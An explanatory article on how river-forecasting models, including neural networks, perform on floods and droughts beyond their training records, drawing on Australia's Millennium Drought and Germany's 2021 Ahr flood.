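# Learned forecasts of floods, droughts and extreme weather beyond the training record

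## Forecasting floods and droughts rarer than the record

River forecasting means estimating how much water a river will carry, given the weather over its catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on the river. Public agencies use these forecasts to warn of floods, run reservoirs and plan for droughts. Nearly all the computer models they use depend on past measurements. A modeller or a training algorithm adjusts the model until it reproduces the flows that gauges recorded over some span of years, called the training record. Since about 2018, neural networks have produced the best average results in river forecasting, and other neural networks now forecast the weather.

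Records are short and the worst events are rare. A gauge with thirty years of data has probably never measured the flood that a dam's designers worry about, and its record may not include a long drought. Hydrologists were arguing about whether fitted models give usable estimates for such events well before neural networks became good at forecasting.

### From rain to river flow

Leaves catch some of the rain, which then evaporates. Some soaks into the soil, where plants draw it up and return it to the air, or it seeps down to groundwater and reaches the river weeks or months later. The rest runs off into the river within hours. Snow holds its water until it melts. Groundwater supplies much of a river's flow between storms, so a drought builds slowly and can outlast the return of rain.

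The share of a storm's rain that runs off quickly depends on how wet the ground is. Dry soil absorbs much of the rain, but saturated soil absorbs almost none. According to *Floods*, by the US Geological Survey (USGS), essentially all the rain in the largest floods becomes streamflow, whether it lands on pavement or soil. Rain can also fall faster than even dry soil can absorb it, which matters most when a short, intense storm hits a small catchment.

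River flow therefore rises slowly with rainfall until the catchment can absorb no more, then rises steeply. If a catchment can still absorb 60 mm of water, a 50 mm storm barely raises the river, a 100 mm storm sends 40 mm into it, and a 150 mm storm sends 90 mm. The largest storm brings 50% more rain than the 100 mm storm but sends more than twice as much water into the river. If no storm in the training record exceeded 60 mm, the record contains very little evidence of where the steeper rise begins.

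### Four kinds of river model

A conceptual model represents the catchment as a few idealised tanks. Rain fills a soil store, which overflows or leaks into a groundwater store, and each store releases water to the river at a rate that depends on its contents. The model's parameters include the capacity of the soil store and the speed of a leak, and calibration means adjusting them until the simulated flow matches the observed flow. An early example, the Stanford Watershed Model of about 1960, had some 30 parameters. Later modellers concluded that a flow record contains enough information to determine only three to six, as Peel and McMahon recount in *Historical Development of Rainfall-Runoff Modelling*. Researchers still use conceptual models such as the Sacramento model, from the United States, and HBV, from Scandinavia, as benchmarks.

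Process-based models compute infiltration, overland flow and channel flow with physical equations, cell by cell over a grid or reach by reach along a river network. Freeze and Harlan published the blueprint in 1969, and the first full system ran in the 1980s. The appeal was that people could in principle measure the parameters in the field, so the models would hold in conditions nobody had recorded. Freeze and Harlan asked whether anyone could measure them accurately enough, and Peel and McMahon consider that question still open. In practice, modellers calibrate these models too. The US National Water Model, for example, simulates hourly flow for rivers across the country. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration calibrated version 2.0 on about 1,400 catchments.

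A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Frame and colleagues trained one with a memory of 128 numbers that used 365 days of weather to predict each daily flow. At each step, learned "gates" control how much of each number to keep, how much of the new weather to add and how much to pass to a final layer, which converts the result into a flow. The numbers in the memory have no physical units and are not constrained to add up to the water that fell. Hydrologists usually train one LSTM on hundreds of catchments together, with a description of each catchment's soil, terrain and climate, so that it can apply patterns learned from one river to another.

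In a hybrid model, a neural network sets the parameters of hydrological equations. It might output a soil water capacity for each patch of land, within a range the modeller fixed in advance, and equations like those of HBV then calculate flow from rain. Training adjusts the network but not the equations. Modellers hope to combine the LSTM's ability to learn from many rivers with equations that conserve water.

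### Return periods and the length of records

Hydrologists express rarity as a return period, the inverse of an event's yearly probability. A 100-year flood is a flow that the river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any given year, so it can occur two years in a row.

The arithmetic shows how little a single gauge can teach about such floods. The chance that a year passes without one is 0.99, and if the years are independent the chance that thirty pass without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or 0.74. So

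$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26,$$

and a 30-year record has a 26% chance of holding even one 100-year flood. The same sum over the 50-year life of a flood-control project gives 39.5%, the figure in VC Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007). That is uncomfortably high for anyone who lives behind the project, and still leaves a model with worse than even odds of ever having had such a flood in its data.

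Pooling data from many rivers provides more examples of rare floods. A catchment-year is one year of data from one catchment, and 10,000 of them should include about 100 floods of the 100-year size. Frame and colleagues' test data covered 7,589 catchment-years from 498 US catchments. In these data, 84 yearly peaks exceeded the estimated 100-year level, compared with the 76 expected from a 1% chance per year.

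Those 84 floods provide less evidence than 84 independent floods would, because one large storm can flood a dozen neighbouring rivers. The 100-year level is also an estimate. Frame and colleagues fitted a statistical curve (a Pearson type III distribution) to the logarithms of each gauge's yearly peaks, using all 26 to 116 years on record. Where the record is short, the 100-year level comes from the far end of the curve, beyond most or all of the measured floods, and one very large new flood can shift it. The method also assumes that the odds of a given flood stay the same from year to year. Frame and colleagues acknowledge that a changing climate or changing land use would break this assumption.

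### Scoring a model

Most studies grade river models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which dates from 1970:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(Q_{\mathrm{obs},t} - Q_{\mathrm{sim},t}\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(Q_{\mathrm{obs},t} - \overline{Q}_{\mathrm{obs}}\right)^2}$$

Here $Q_{\mathrm{obs},t}$ is the observed flow at time $t$, $Q_{\mathrm{sim},t}$ is the simulated flow, and $\overline{Q}_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the mean of the observed flows. The numerator is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the denominator is the same sum for a forecast that always gives the observed mean. A perfect simulation scores 1, one as accurate as the mean forecast scores 0, and the score has no lower limit.

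Peak error is the percentage by which a model misses the highest flow of an event, $|Q_{\mathrm{obs}} - Q_{\mathrm{sim}}| / Q_{\mathrm{obs}}$ at the peak. It does not measure error in the rest of the event, and it normally excludes timing, which researchers report separately.

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so high flows have a strong influence on NSE, as *RiverFormer* (2026), a paper on a streamflow forecasting network, points out. One might expect a model that misses a great flood to score badly. It need not. Take ten days of invented flows, in cubic metres per second, on a river that overtops its banks at 140:

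| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 160 | 60 | 40 |

Model A is exactly right on nine days but forecasts 100 on day 8, when the river reached 160. Its squared error is 60², or 3,600. The squared deviations of the observations from their mean of 60 add up to 22,400, so the NSE is 0.84, which most hydrologists would call very good. But its forecast of the peak is 37.5% too low, and it triggers no warning. Model B is off by 20 on each of the other nine days and exact on day 8. Its squared errors also add up to 3,600, so it has the same NSE, but it would have triggered the warning.

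A missed flood can count for even less in a real test, which runs for years. Suppose the daily flow has a standard deviation of 40 over ten years. The lower sum is then 3,650 × 1,600, or 5.84 million, and a flood day that the model misses by 300 adds 90,000 to the upper sum, which lowers the NSE by about 0.015. On rivers that are nearly dry for most of the year, one or two floods determine the score instead. *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling* (Clark, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) found that a handful of data points can affect NSE so much that its value is often quite uncertain. Both effects are reasons to check how well a model forecasts the floods themselves.

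*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) compares an LSTM with a hybrid model on 492 US catchments. The LSTM had a slightly higher median hourly NSE (0.726 versus 0.710), but for floods above the 100-year level its peak error was 59.4%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The two models ran on different weather data, which may account for some of the difference in peaks.

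A model can also have a high NSE and still simulate dry years poorly, which matters for drought forecasting. In a river fed by snowmelt the flow rises every spring, so a model that repeats the typical year will predict flow much better than the observed mean does, even though it doesn't distinguish wet years from dry ones. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026) documented this weakness in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*.

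### What "outside the record" can mean

"Working outside the record" can refer to three different situations, and a model can handle one but fail in another.

When rain is heavier than any in the record, a conceptual model has to put the extra water somewhere, in a store or in the river. An LSTM doesn't have to account for that water, and Frame and colleagues note that it could simply drop the excess from its memory. Modellers can test this case with design storms, which are artificial rainfall events of a chosen return period that engineers normally use to size dams and drains. They can make these storms as large as needed, but no gauge has measured a river's response to them. The test can therefore show that a model's answer is implausible or differs from another model's, but not how far either is from the truth.

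A river's flow can exceed any in the record without record rain. The USGS explains that a 100-year storm often doesn't cause a 100-year flood, because the ground is dry, the rain covers only part of the catchment, or the storm is short and the catchment large. By the same reasoning, moderately heavy rain on waterlogged soil can cause an unprecedented flood. The withheld-flood test checks predictions of high flows. The modeller trains a model without the years that contain the largest floods, then compares its predictions for those years with measured flows. But because the modeller chooses those years by flow, their rain may be well within the range of the training data. With pooled training, a flow that is unprecedented on one river may also be ordinary, relative to catchment area, on a wetter river in the same data set. Tests of weather models on record-breaking events similarly compare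 forecasts with observed weather that exceeded everything in the training record for that place and season.

A forecast can also go beyond the record when every input is familiar but the combination, or the climate, is new. Most droughts are like this. No single dry day is unusual, but the tenth dry year in a row may be, and so may ordinary rainfall in a much warmer decade. The differential split-sample test, which the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed in the 1980s, calibrates a model in one climate, such as wet years, and tests it in a contrasting one, such as dry years. Another approach changes a single input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the simulated river responds as physics requires. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of this type, is based on the argument that a good score on one record is little evidence of how a model will perform in other basins, periods and climates. Advocates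 of LSTMs reply that pooled training already covers many climates, so if a catchment turns drier, the network can draw on what it learned from catchments that were always dry.

### The old dispute

Hydrologists have long disagreed about which models to trust for floods and droughts rarer than the record. Todini (2007), in *Hydrological catchment modelling*, described physical modellers who had "no confidence" in data-driven output because it depended so heavily on training sets, and data-driven modellers who answered that their forecasts were better. The physical modellers reasoned that water is conserved in a flood of any size, whereas a statistical pattern may not hold beyond the data that produced it. Their opponents could point out that conceptual and process-based models also take their parameters from calibration, and so also extrapolate to extreme events. There was little evidence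 on the question. Todini complained in *Hydrological catchment modelling and forecasting uncertainty* that modellers tended to promote their own approaches, and the doubts about neural networks dated from small, early ones. Frame and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet tested whether those doubts applied to modern networks.

By then there was little doubt that LSTMs led on average scores. *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) reported that its LSTM was more accurate outside its training sample than leading hydrological models were inside theirs. The lead has since narrowed. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) used AI agents to help refine a model that moves water between stores, with 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network in its daily calculation. Its median NSE was 0.863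 on British catchments, against 0.869 for an LSTM, and 0.765 on US catchments, against 0.751. It also outscored the LSTM in Australia. An average of several LSTMs still scores slightly higher than an average of several of Xia's models. These are again scores over whole test periods, here 2011 to 2019, and two models with the same score can still differ widely on a flood larger than any in their training years.

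## Testing river models on Australia's Millennium Drought

By the 1980s, hydrologists routinely calibrated a river model on one part of a flow record and checked it on the rest. If both parts have a similar climate, the check does not test how the model behaves in a different one. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed four tests, with harder tests for models intended for harder tasks.

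### Klemeš's four tests

| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of one catchment's record | The rest of that record | Same river, similar climate |
| Proxy-basin | One catchment | A neighbouring catchment | A river without a gauge |
| Differential split-sample | Wet years, for example | Dry years in the same catchment | Same river, changed climate |
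| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years in one catchment | Dry years in a neighbouring one | A river without a gauge, changed climate |

Klemeš called the tests operational because they put a model in situations as close as possible to its intended use and check only whether the simulated flow agrees with the observed flow. He claimed "no new and original ideas" for the scheme and described the power of the tests as modest. Passing all of them is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

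A model that fails a split-record test can't do the job as calibrated, but one that passes has only done a similar job once, in the climates on record. If the driest decade on record had 10% less rain than the wettest, no split of that record can show what the model does when rainfall drops by 30%. A model can also get the flow right for the wrong reasons. For example, it might evaporate too much water and lose too little to deep groundwater, and these errors may no longer cancel when the climate changes.

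Few modellers ran the harder tests before the 2010s. An early exception was *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (Refsgaard and Knudsen, 1996), which compared a conceptual model, a process-based model and one of intermediate complexity on three catchments in Zimbabwe. *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2016) cites the result as evidence that more complex models don't predict flow any better after a change in climate. Three catchments are a small sample, but the comparison is one of the few to include a process-based model.

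### Every pairing of ten-year periods

A differential split-sample test usually yields only two or three contrasting periods per river. The modeller must also decide beforehand which feature of the climate matters, since the driest years may not be the warmest. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) removed both restrictions in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* with the generalized split-sample test. They slid a ten-year window along each flow record, one year at a time, and calibrated the model separately on every window. They tested each calibration on every window that didn't overlap with it, and looked for a link between the errors and the climate only after these tests.

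The study tested three conceptual models with four to seven calibrated parameters (GR4J, MORDOR6 and SIMHYD) on 216 catchments in south-eastern Australia, mostly with data from 1974 to 2006. Each catchment provided 125 pairings on average, which gave about 27,000 tests per model.

Coron and colleagues did not compare NSE values between periods, because the variance of the observed flow, on which NSE depends, differs between wet and dry decades. They measured the cost of moving a calibration from one period to another instead:

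$$\mathrm{loss}_{D \to R} = \frac{\varepsilon_{D \to R}}{\varepsilon_{R \to R}} - 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{D \to R}$ is the model's error in period $R$ with parameters calibrated on period $D$, and $\varepsilon_{R \to R}$ is its error in $R$ with parameters calibrated on $R$. The error combines the typical daily error, computed on square roots of flow so that floods don't dominate, with the error in total volume. A loss of 0.2 means the parameters calibrated on $D$ produce 20% more error in $R$ than those calibrated on $R$.

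Even between periods with similar rainfall, the median loss was 18 to 20%. When the calibration period was 15% wetter than the test period, the loss rose to about 30% for GR4J and SIMHYD and 40% for MORDOR6. The loss was smaller when parameters were moved from a dry period to a wet one. Differences in temperature or potential evaporation had no comparable effect.

Models consistently simulated too much flow in periods drier than the one they were calibrated on, and too little in wetter periods. When rainfall differed by 10 to 20% between the two periods and potential evaporation by 1 to 2%, the error in mean flow was about 20%. Vaze and colleagues had suggested in 2010, after tests in 61 Australian catchments, that a calibration remains acceptable if rainfall is no more than 15% below or 20% above that of the calibration years.

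These rivers are hard to simulate because so little of the rain reaches them. In Coron and colleagues' data, the median rainfall was 860 mm a year and the median runoff was 120 mm. In a catchment with those values, about 740 mm never reaches the river, and nearly all of that returns to the air. If a model underestimates this loss by 5%, its simulated runoff is 37 mm, or 31%, too high.

The average also hides large differences between rivers. On the Rose River, the loss was about the same whatever the rainfall of the calibration period. On Pranjip Creek, the simulated flows for 1978–1987 varied widely, and wetter calibration periods almost always gave higher flows. Coron and colleagues found no catchment characteristic that explained such differences, though the largest errors occurred where little of the rain became runoff. They add that some losses may come from changes in gauging or land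 use rather than climate.

Tests elsewhere have not always shown the same sensitivity. Vormoor, Heistermann and colleagues (2018), in *Hydrological model parameter (in)stability*, applied the method to the HBV model in five Norwegian catchments, where the largest flood of the year comes from snowmelt in some years and from autumn rain in others. Performance dropped by 5 to 17% on average when they moved the model's parameters to another period, but it dropped no further when the type of flood changed as well. This test concerned the season of floods, whereas the Australian one concerned total rainfall. Also, roughly 60 to 80% of the precipitation in the Norwegian catchments reaches the river, so an error in evaporation distorts the flow much less than it does in the Australian catchments.

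### Thirteen dry years

The Millennium Drought lasted from 1997 to 2009 and affected more than 500,000 square kilometres of south-eastern Australia. In many places it was the longest drought in 100 to 150 years of records, and researchers have estimated the return period of the river-flow deficit at more than 300 years. Cities restricted water use and built desalination plants.

During the drought, river flow fell by more than the lack of rain would explain. Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought*, report that Saft and colleagues compared years of equal rainfall before and during the drought and found significantly less flow during it in about half of the catchments. This change, which hydrologists call a shift in the rainfall–runoff relationship, was most common in dry, flat catchments with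 little forest. Heavy rain ended the drought in 2010, but Peterson and colleagues found that in 2017 more than half of the shifted catchments in the state of Victoria still produced less river flow from an average year of rain than they had before 1997.

The drought provided a natural differential split-sample test of river models. In *How does the performance of rainfall-runoff models degrade due to multi-annual drought?*, Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2022) ran five conceptual models (GR4J, SIMHYD, IHACRES, Sacramento and HBV) in 155 Victorian catchments and scored many aspects of the simulated flow before, during and after the drought.

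Most scores fell during the drought, mainly because the models simulated too much water. The simulated timing and shape of the rises and falls worsened less, as did the flow-duration curve, which ranks a river's daily flows from highest to lowest. Real flows had shrunk by similar proportions in wet and dry spells, so the models overestimated flow throughout but still simulated its rises and falls at about the right times.

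The size of the failure is clearest in the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which many hydrologists now use alongside NSE:

$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, $\alpha$ is the ratio of their standard deviations, and $\beta$ is the ratio of their means. A perfect simulation scores 1. A forecast that always gives the observed mean scores about −0.41 on KGE but 0 on NSE. A model that simulates exactly 1.5 times the observed flow every day has perfect timing ($r = 1$), but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1.5, so its KGE is 0.29.

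*"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient* (Trotter, Saft and colleagues, 2021) calibrated the same models on records up to 1996, which averaged more than thirty years and contained many short dry spells. The models' median KGEs during the drought ranged from 0.17 for GR4J to 0.63 for IHACRES.

All five models maintain a water balance, but that doesn't determine how rain is divided between the river and everywhere else. Parameters calibrated on wetter years set the shares here, so a model can send far too much rain to the river and still maintain its water balance.

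Trotter and colleagues (2022) found that the models mostly did not regain their skill when the rain returned, and made very similar errors in the decade after the drought. They also found that the models performed disproportionately worse in the long drought than in single years before it that were just as dry. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought*, a fuller account of the experiment, concludes that this is likely because errors accumulate and worsen from one dry year to the next.

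### Where the missing water went

Hydrologists have not yet agreed on an explanation for the shifts. After a workshop in late 2020, Fowler and a large group of colleagues compared 24 proposed explanations with the evidence, asking why this drought differed from earlier ones and why some catchments shifted while others didn't. They judged 3 plausible, 11 plausible with reservations and 10 inconsistent with the evidence.

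Some proposed explanations concern the timing of rain. Autumn rainfall declined especially sharply in many areas, and in this region autumn rain wets the soil before the main season of river flow. If the soil takes longer to fill, less of the winter rain runs off. Longer dry spells between storms and fewer heavy storms could also reduce runoff.

The group mainly points to the length of the drought and its effect on groundwater. Year after year, less water reached the water table, and it sank. The layer of unsaturated ground above it thickened, which altered how rain recharged the groundwater, and streams lost part of their connection to the water below. Greater evaporative demand and small private dams that capture runoff also contributed. Peterson and colleagues, who studied why catchments failed to recover, thought the best explanation was that plants and soil were returning more of each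 millimetre of rain to the air.

Groundwater loss could explain why conceptual models would miss the shift. If a model's soil store holds 150 mm and empties every summer, it is as empty after the first dry year as after the tenth, so the model treats both years alike. An aquifer that loses 40 mm a year has a deficit of 400 mm after ten years, and rain must make up much of it before groundwater feeds the river as it used to.

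Zhang, Fowler and Peel (2025), in *Can conceptual rainfall-runoff models capture multi-annual storage dynamics?*, tested this idea on 46 conceptual models. They proposed that a model needs a store for long-term behaviour, that this store must not feed the river directly, and that it must be able to lose water in some other way, such as evaporation or underground outflow. They ran each model in three catchments where storage had declined over several years, and in an invented drought designed to test delayed recovery. Five of the nine models with all three features passed both tests, compared with one of the other 37.

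Structure therefore made a large difference, but four of the nine models with the full structure still failed. In some cases the equations or the calibration settings kept the slow store from behaving slowly. In *Let's not forget about long droughts*, an editor's comment on the published study, Kollet (2026) called the results "quite sobering" and noted that calibration generally didn't help and could cause massive overfitting. Kollet concluded that hydrologists should represent complex physical processes in more detail and not assume that simpler models are better.

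That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which tested only conceptual models, not process-based ones. Results from the drought also don't show that a more physical design is safer. Fowler and colleagues' 2016 study describes SIMHYD as an attempt to represent physical processes in separate components, whereas the designers of IHACRES worked mainly from how many parameters a flow record can support. In the study's tests on dry years, IHACRES did better than the other four models, including SIMHYD. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the improvement came from one process, slow storage, which most of the models lacked.

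In *Variable storage capacity in hydrological models to enhance performance under contrasting climates*, Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler fix, letting the size of each model's main store depend on the climate of recent years. The change added two parameters, and the store generally grew during dry periods. The modified models had much smaller volume errors in both the drought and the wettest decade on record. Because both periods were used for calibration, the result shows that one set of parameters can fit both climates, but not that it would have predicted the drought.

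### The reply from calibration

A model that fails a differential split-sample test might have passed with parameter values other than the ones calibration selected. Fowler and colleagues (2016) examined how often this was the case across 430 combinations of five models and 86 Australian catchments. For each catchment, they set aside the seven consecutive years with the lowest flow and treated the rest of the record as the "non-dry" period.

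They first ran the usual test, calibrating all five models on the non-dry years and then testing them on the dry ones. Every model had a median KGE of at least 0.8 in the calibration years, but scores dropped markedly in the dry years. GR4J and a modified version of it fitted the calibration years best, yet their dry-year KGE was below zero in more than a quarter of catchments.

They then searched for parameter sets that offered the best compromises between the two periods. These form a curve called a Pareto front, along which a model can improve in one period only by getting worse in the other. When calibrated on the non-dry years of the Rocky River in South Australia, IHACRES scored 0.84 in those years and 0.58 in the dry years. When calibrated on the dry years, it scored 0.83 in those years and 0.62 in the non-dry years. Between these extremes, the search found parameter sets that scored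 above 0.8 in both periods. Fowler and colleagues call such a case a false negative, because the model did poorly on the test even though it could simulate both climates.

| | KGE above 0.7 in both periods | KGE above 0.8 in both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and catchment | 430 | 430 |
| Failed the usual test | 282 | 347 |
| Failed, but a suitable parameter set existed | 155 | 120 |
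| No suitable parameter set found | 127 | 227 |

More than half of the failures came from calibration at the lower standard, and about a third at the higher standard. Even picking the best of the five models for each river, a modeller would have found no suitable parameter set in 12 of the 86 catchments at the lower standard and 30 at the higher one. Those catchments tended to be drier and flatter, with larger drops in flow.

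This weakens the case against the models, but it doesn't offer a way to forecast the next drought. The search could find the robust parameters only because it used data from the dry years. A modeller in 1996 with a dozen parameter sets of similar quality would have had no obvious way to tell which would hold up. Fowler and colleagues present the search as a check on existing tests, not as a new method of calibration.

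### Calibrating on the whole record

Modellers who need a forecast usually run a differential split-sample test and then recalibrate the model on all the data. The argument for recalibrating is that the final model should be fitted to every kind of weather on record, including the worst, in case a drought as severe as the Millennium Drought returns.

Trotter and colleagues (2021) tested that argument by extending the calibration period to include the drought and then scoring the models on the drought itself. The drought made up 29% of the calibration data on average. This was an easy test, because the models were scored on data used to calibrate them. Even so, median KGE rose by an average of only 0.012, and the improvement was not statistically significant for any of the five models. Models calibrated on the drought alone scored much higher, and adding the drought to the longer record closed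 only 1.9% of that gap. With the drought included, the models still simulated too much water.

Adding the years after the drought as well helped a little more. Median KGE in those years rose significantly for three of the models, by 0.09 on average, but the errors in volume didn't improve significantly for any of them. The calibration penalised error in total volume only over the whole record, so a model could avoid the penalty by simulating too much flow in dry years and too little in wet ones.

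Trotter and colleagues still support calibration on diverse climates, because it improved almost every score slightly. They suggest that modellers also give dry periods explicit weight, for example by scoring each sub-period separately and averaging the scores. Li and colleagues proposed in 2012 that modellers calibrate on dry years to predict a dry climate and on wet years to predict a wet one. Fowler and colleagues observed in 2016 that this approach works only within the range of climates the record covers.

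Calibration on the whole record also leaves no years for an independent test. *Technical Note – RAT* (Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robustness assessment test partly for this situation. The test needs only one simulation of at least 20 years. The modeller calculates the error in total flow for each year and checks whether it correlates with that year's temperature, rainfall or humidity index, which is rainfall divided by potential evaporation. A model that simulates too much flow in dry years and too little in wet ones would show a clear correlation. Because the test needs no recalibration, it also suits models with fixed parameters and process-based models that are slow to calibrate.

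Nicolle and colleagues tested the method on GR4J in 21 French catchments, using data up to 2020. The trends closely matched those from Coron and colleagues' much more laborious method. Fifteen of the 21 catchments showed some dependence on climate. Across all catchments, 29 of the 63 correlations were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about three.

A drift in rainfall measurements or a new reservoir can also produce a significant correlation, so finding one doesn't prove that the model is at fault. When Nicolle and colleagues changed the source of the weather data, the number of failures changed. Finding no correlation is also weak evidence that a model is sound, for the reason Klemeš gave, because the test can't go beyond the climates in the record. The test also treats each year separately, although the Australian models did worse in a long run of dry years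 than in single years that were equally dry. A modeller applying it to Victorian records in 1996 would have had only shorter dry spells to examine, and might well have passed models that failed over the next thirteen years.

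## The 2021 Ahr flood and tests with floods that have not happened

In July 2021, a flood on the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, exceeded the range of the river's flow record in one evening. The gauge at Altenahr measures the water from 747 square kilometres of hills and has a continuous record from 1946. The largest earlier flood in that record, in June 2016, peaked at 236 m³/s, and the official estimate of the 100-year flood was 241 m³/s, according to Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023). The 2021 flood was three to four times as large.

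### The night of 14 July

June had been wet, and the soil was nearly saturated when 103 mm of rain fell on the catchment in 24 hours, one and a half times the average for all of July. *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022), the report of the state's environment agency, reconstructs what followed. The river at Altenahr normally stands at about 0.75 m, and its previous record was 3.71 m. That evening it rose by more than seven metres in six hours. The gauge last recorded 5.75 m, at 20:45, before the water destroyed the station. Flood marks indicate a peak of about 10 m, around two in the morning. Debris had blocked the bridges, so water backed up behind them and surged downstream when they collapsed. The agency calculates that the peak would have been two to three metres lower without these effects.

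The flood killed 134 people in the valley by the agency's count, or 135 according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Fünf Jahre später* (2026), and destroyed or badly damaged about 9,000 buildings. Berkler and colleagues estimate the peak flow at 750 to 1,000 m³/s. The state's maps of extreme floods on the Ahr had assumed about 300 m³/s, which is 1.26 times the 100-year flow, and showed fairly little flooding in the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler. Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) report in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* that more than half of the dead had lived in that town.

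The state's forecasters were running a water-balance model, LARSIM, on the latest weather forecasts. In the morning it predicted a peak of 2.5 m at Altenahr, and late in the evening it predicted 7 m. Much of the error came from the rain, since the amount that fell was near or above the top of the weather service's forecast range. Even the rainfall the agency derived from its stations was about 15% too low. Berkler and colleagues conclude that nobody could have forecast a 10 m peak from the data available that day. A better river model, learned or not, would have had the same rainfall data and no information about the bridges.

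### Turning a record into a 100-year flood

The hazard estimate is a separate matter, because it was in place years before the storm. To produce one, a hydrologist takes the highest flow of each year, which at Altenahr gives 74 values for 1946 to 2019, and ranks them. The largest of 74 gets a provisional return period of 75 years, the second largest 37.5 years, and so on. Anything rarer has to come from a curve fitted to these points. Rhineland-Palatinate, the state through which most of the Ahr flows, uses the generalised extreme value distribution:

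$$F(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that the highest flow of a year stays below $x$. The parameter $\mu$ sets the position of the curve, $\sigma$ its spread and $\xi$ its shape, meaning how slowly the probability falls as floods get larger. The $T$-year flood is the flow at which $F = 1 - 1/T$:

$$x_T = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(\left[-\ln\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right]^{-\xi} - 1\right)$$

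Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted this curve to the 74 yearly peaks and found that it matched them very well. The fit gave a shape parameter of 0.06, a 100-year flood of 227 m³/s and a 1,000-year flood of 322 m³/s. On this curve, the 2021 flood has a return period of more than 100 million years.

Floods like this had happened in the valley before. Roggenkamp and Herget had used flood marks on buildings and reconstructions of the old river channel to estimate the flow of five floods from before the gauge was installed. The July 1804 flood reached about 1,090 m³/s at Altenahr, with a plausible range of 850 to 1,440, and the June 1910 flood reached about 500 m³/s. The other three, in 1888, 1918 and 1920, were between 170 and 280 m³/s. The official estimate left out all five because the continuous record starts in 1946. Floods had exceeded the "extreme" flow on the official maps three times in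 218 years, although the fitted curve gives that flow a return period of 419 years.

To add the old floods, Vorogushyn and colleagues had to fill the unmeasured years between them. They assumed that ordinary years before 1946 resembled ordinary years since, and drew values at random from the smaller measured peaks. They also started the extended series some years before 1804, because a series that begins with a great flood makes such floods look too frequent. The extended series was 228 to 260 years long. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times, each time drawing the historical flows from within their ranges of uncertainty, and fitted the curve to every version.

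| Return period (years) | Gauge record only (m³/s) | With the historical floods (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 143 | 151 |
| 100 | 227 | 315 |
| 1,000 | 322 | 609 |
| 10,000 | about 430 | about 1,140 |

The middle two rows are Vorogushyn and colleagues' results, with medians in the last column. The other two rows come from solving the formula for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with their published values. In both columns, $\mu$ is roughly 70 and $\sigma$ roughly 29, so nearly all of the difference comes from the shape parameter, which rises from 0.06 to 0.26.

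The same parameter makes the uncertainty grow with the return period. For large $T$, the term in square brackets is close to $1/T$, so the flow grows roughly in step with $T^{\xi}$. Each tenfold increase in return period multiplies $T^{\xi}$ by 1.15 if $\xi$ is 0.06 and by 1.82 if it is 0.26, so an error in $\xi$ that hardly affects the 10-year flood compounds with each increase. A short record gives a poor estimate of $\xi$ because only its few largest floods bear on it directly. Even with the historical floods included, $\xi$ ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4 across the 10,000 versions. The 90% interval was 269 to 365 m³/s for the 100-year flood, 465 to 795 m³/s for the 1,000-year flood, and about 2,600 to 58,700 years for the return period of the 2021 flood.

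Those intervals assume that a single curve of this type can describe every flood on the river, which is doubtful. The estimates for 1804 and 1910 both lie outside the 90% band of the new curve. Most yearly peaks on the Ahr come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. Floods from rare summer storms may belong to a different population from the winter floods that make up most of the data. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) describes a similar split at Pueblo Dam in Colorado, where floods larger than about the 11-year flood tend to have a different cause from smaller ones. When Berkler and colleagues assumed a 2021 peak of 1,000 m³/s and included that flood and the historical ones, a single curve gave a return period of about 850 years. Separate curves for winter and summer gave 450 to 550 years.

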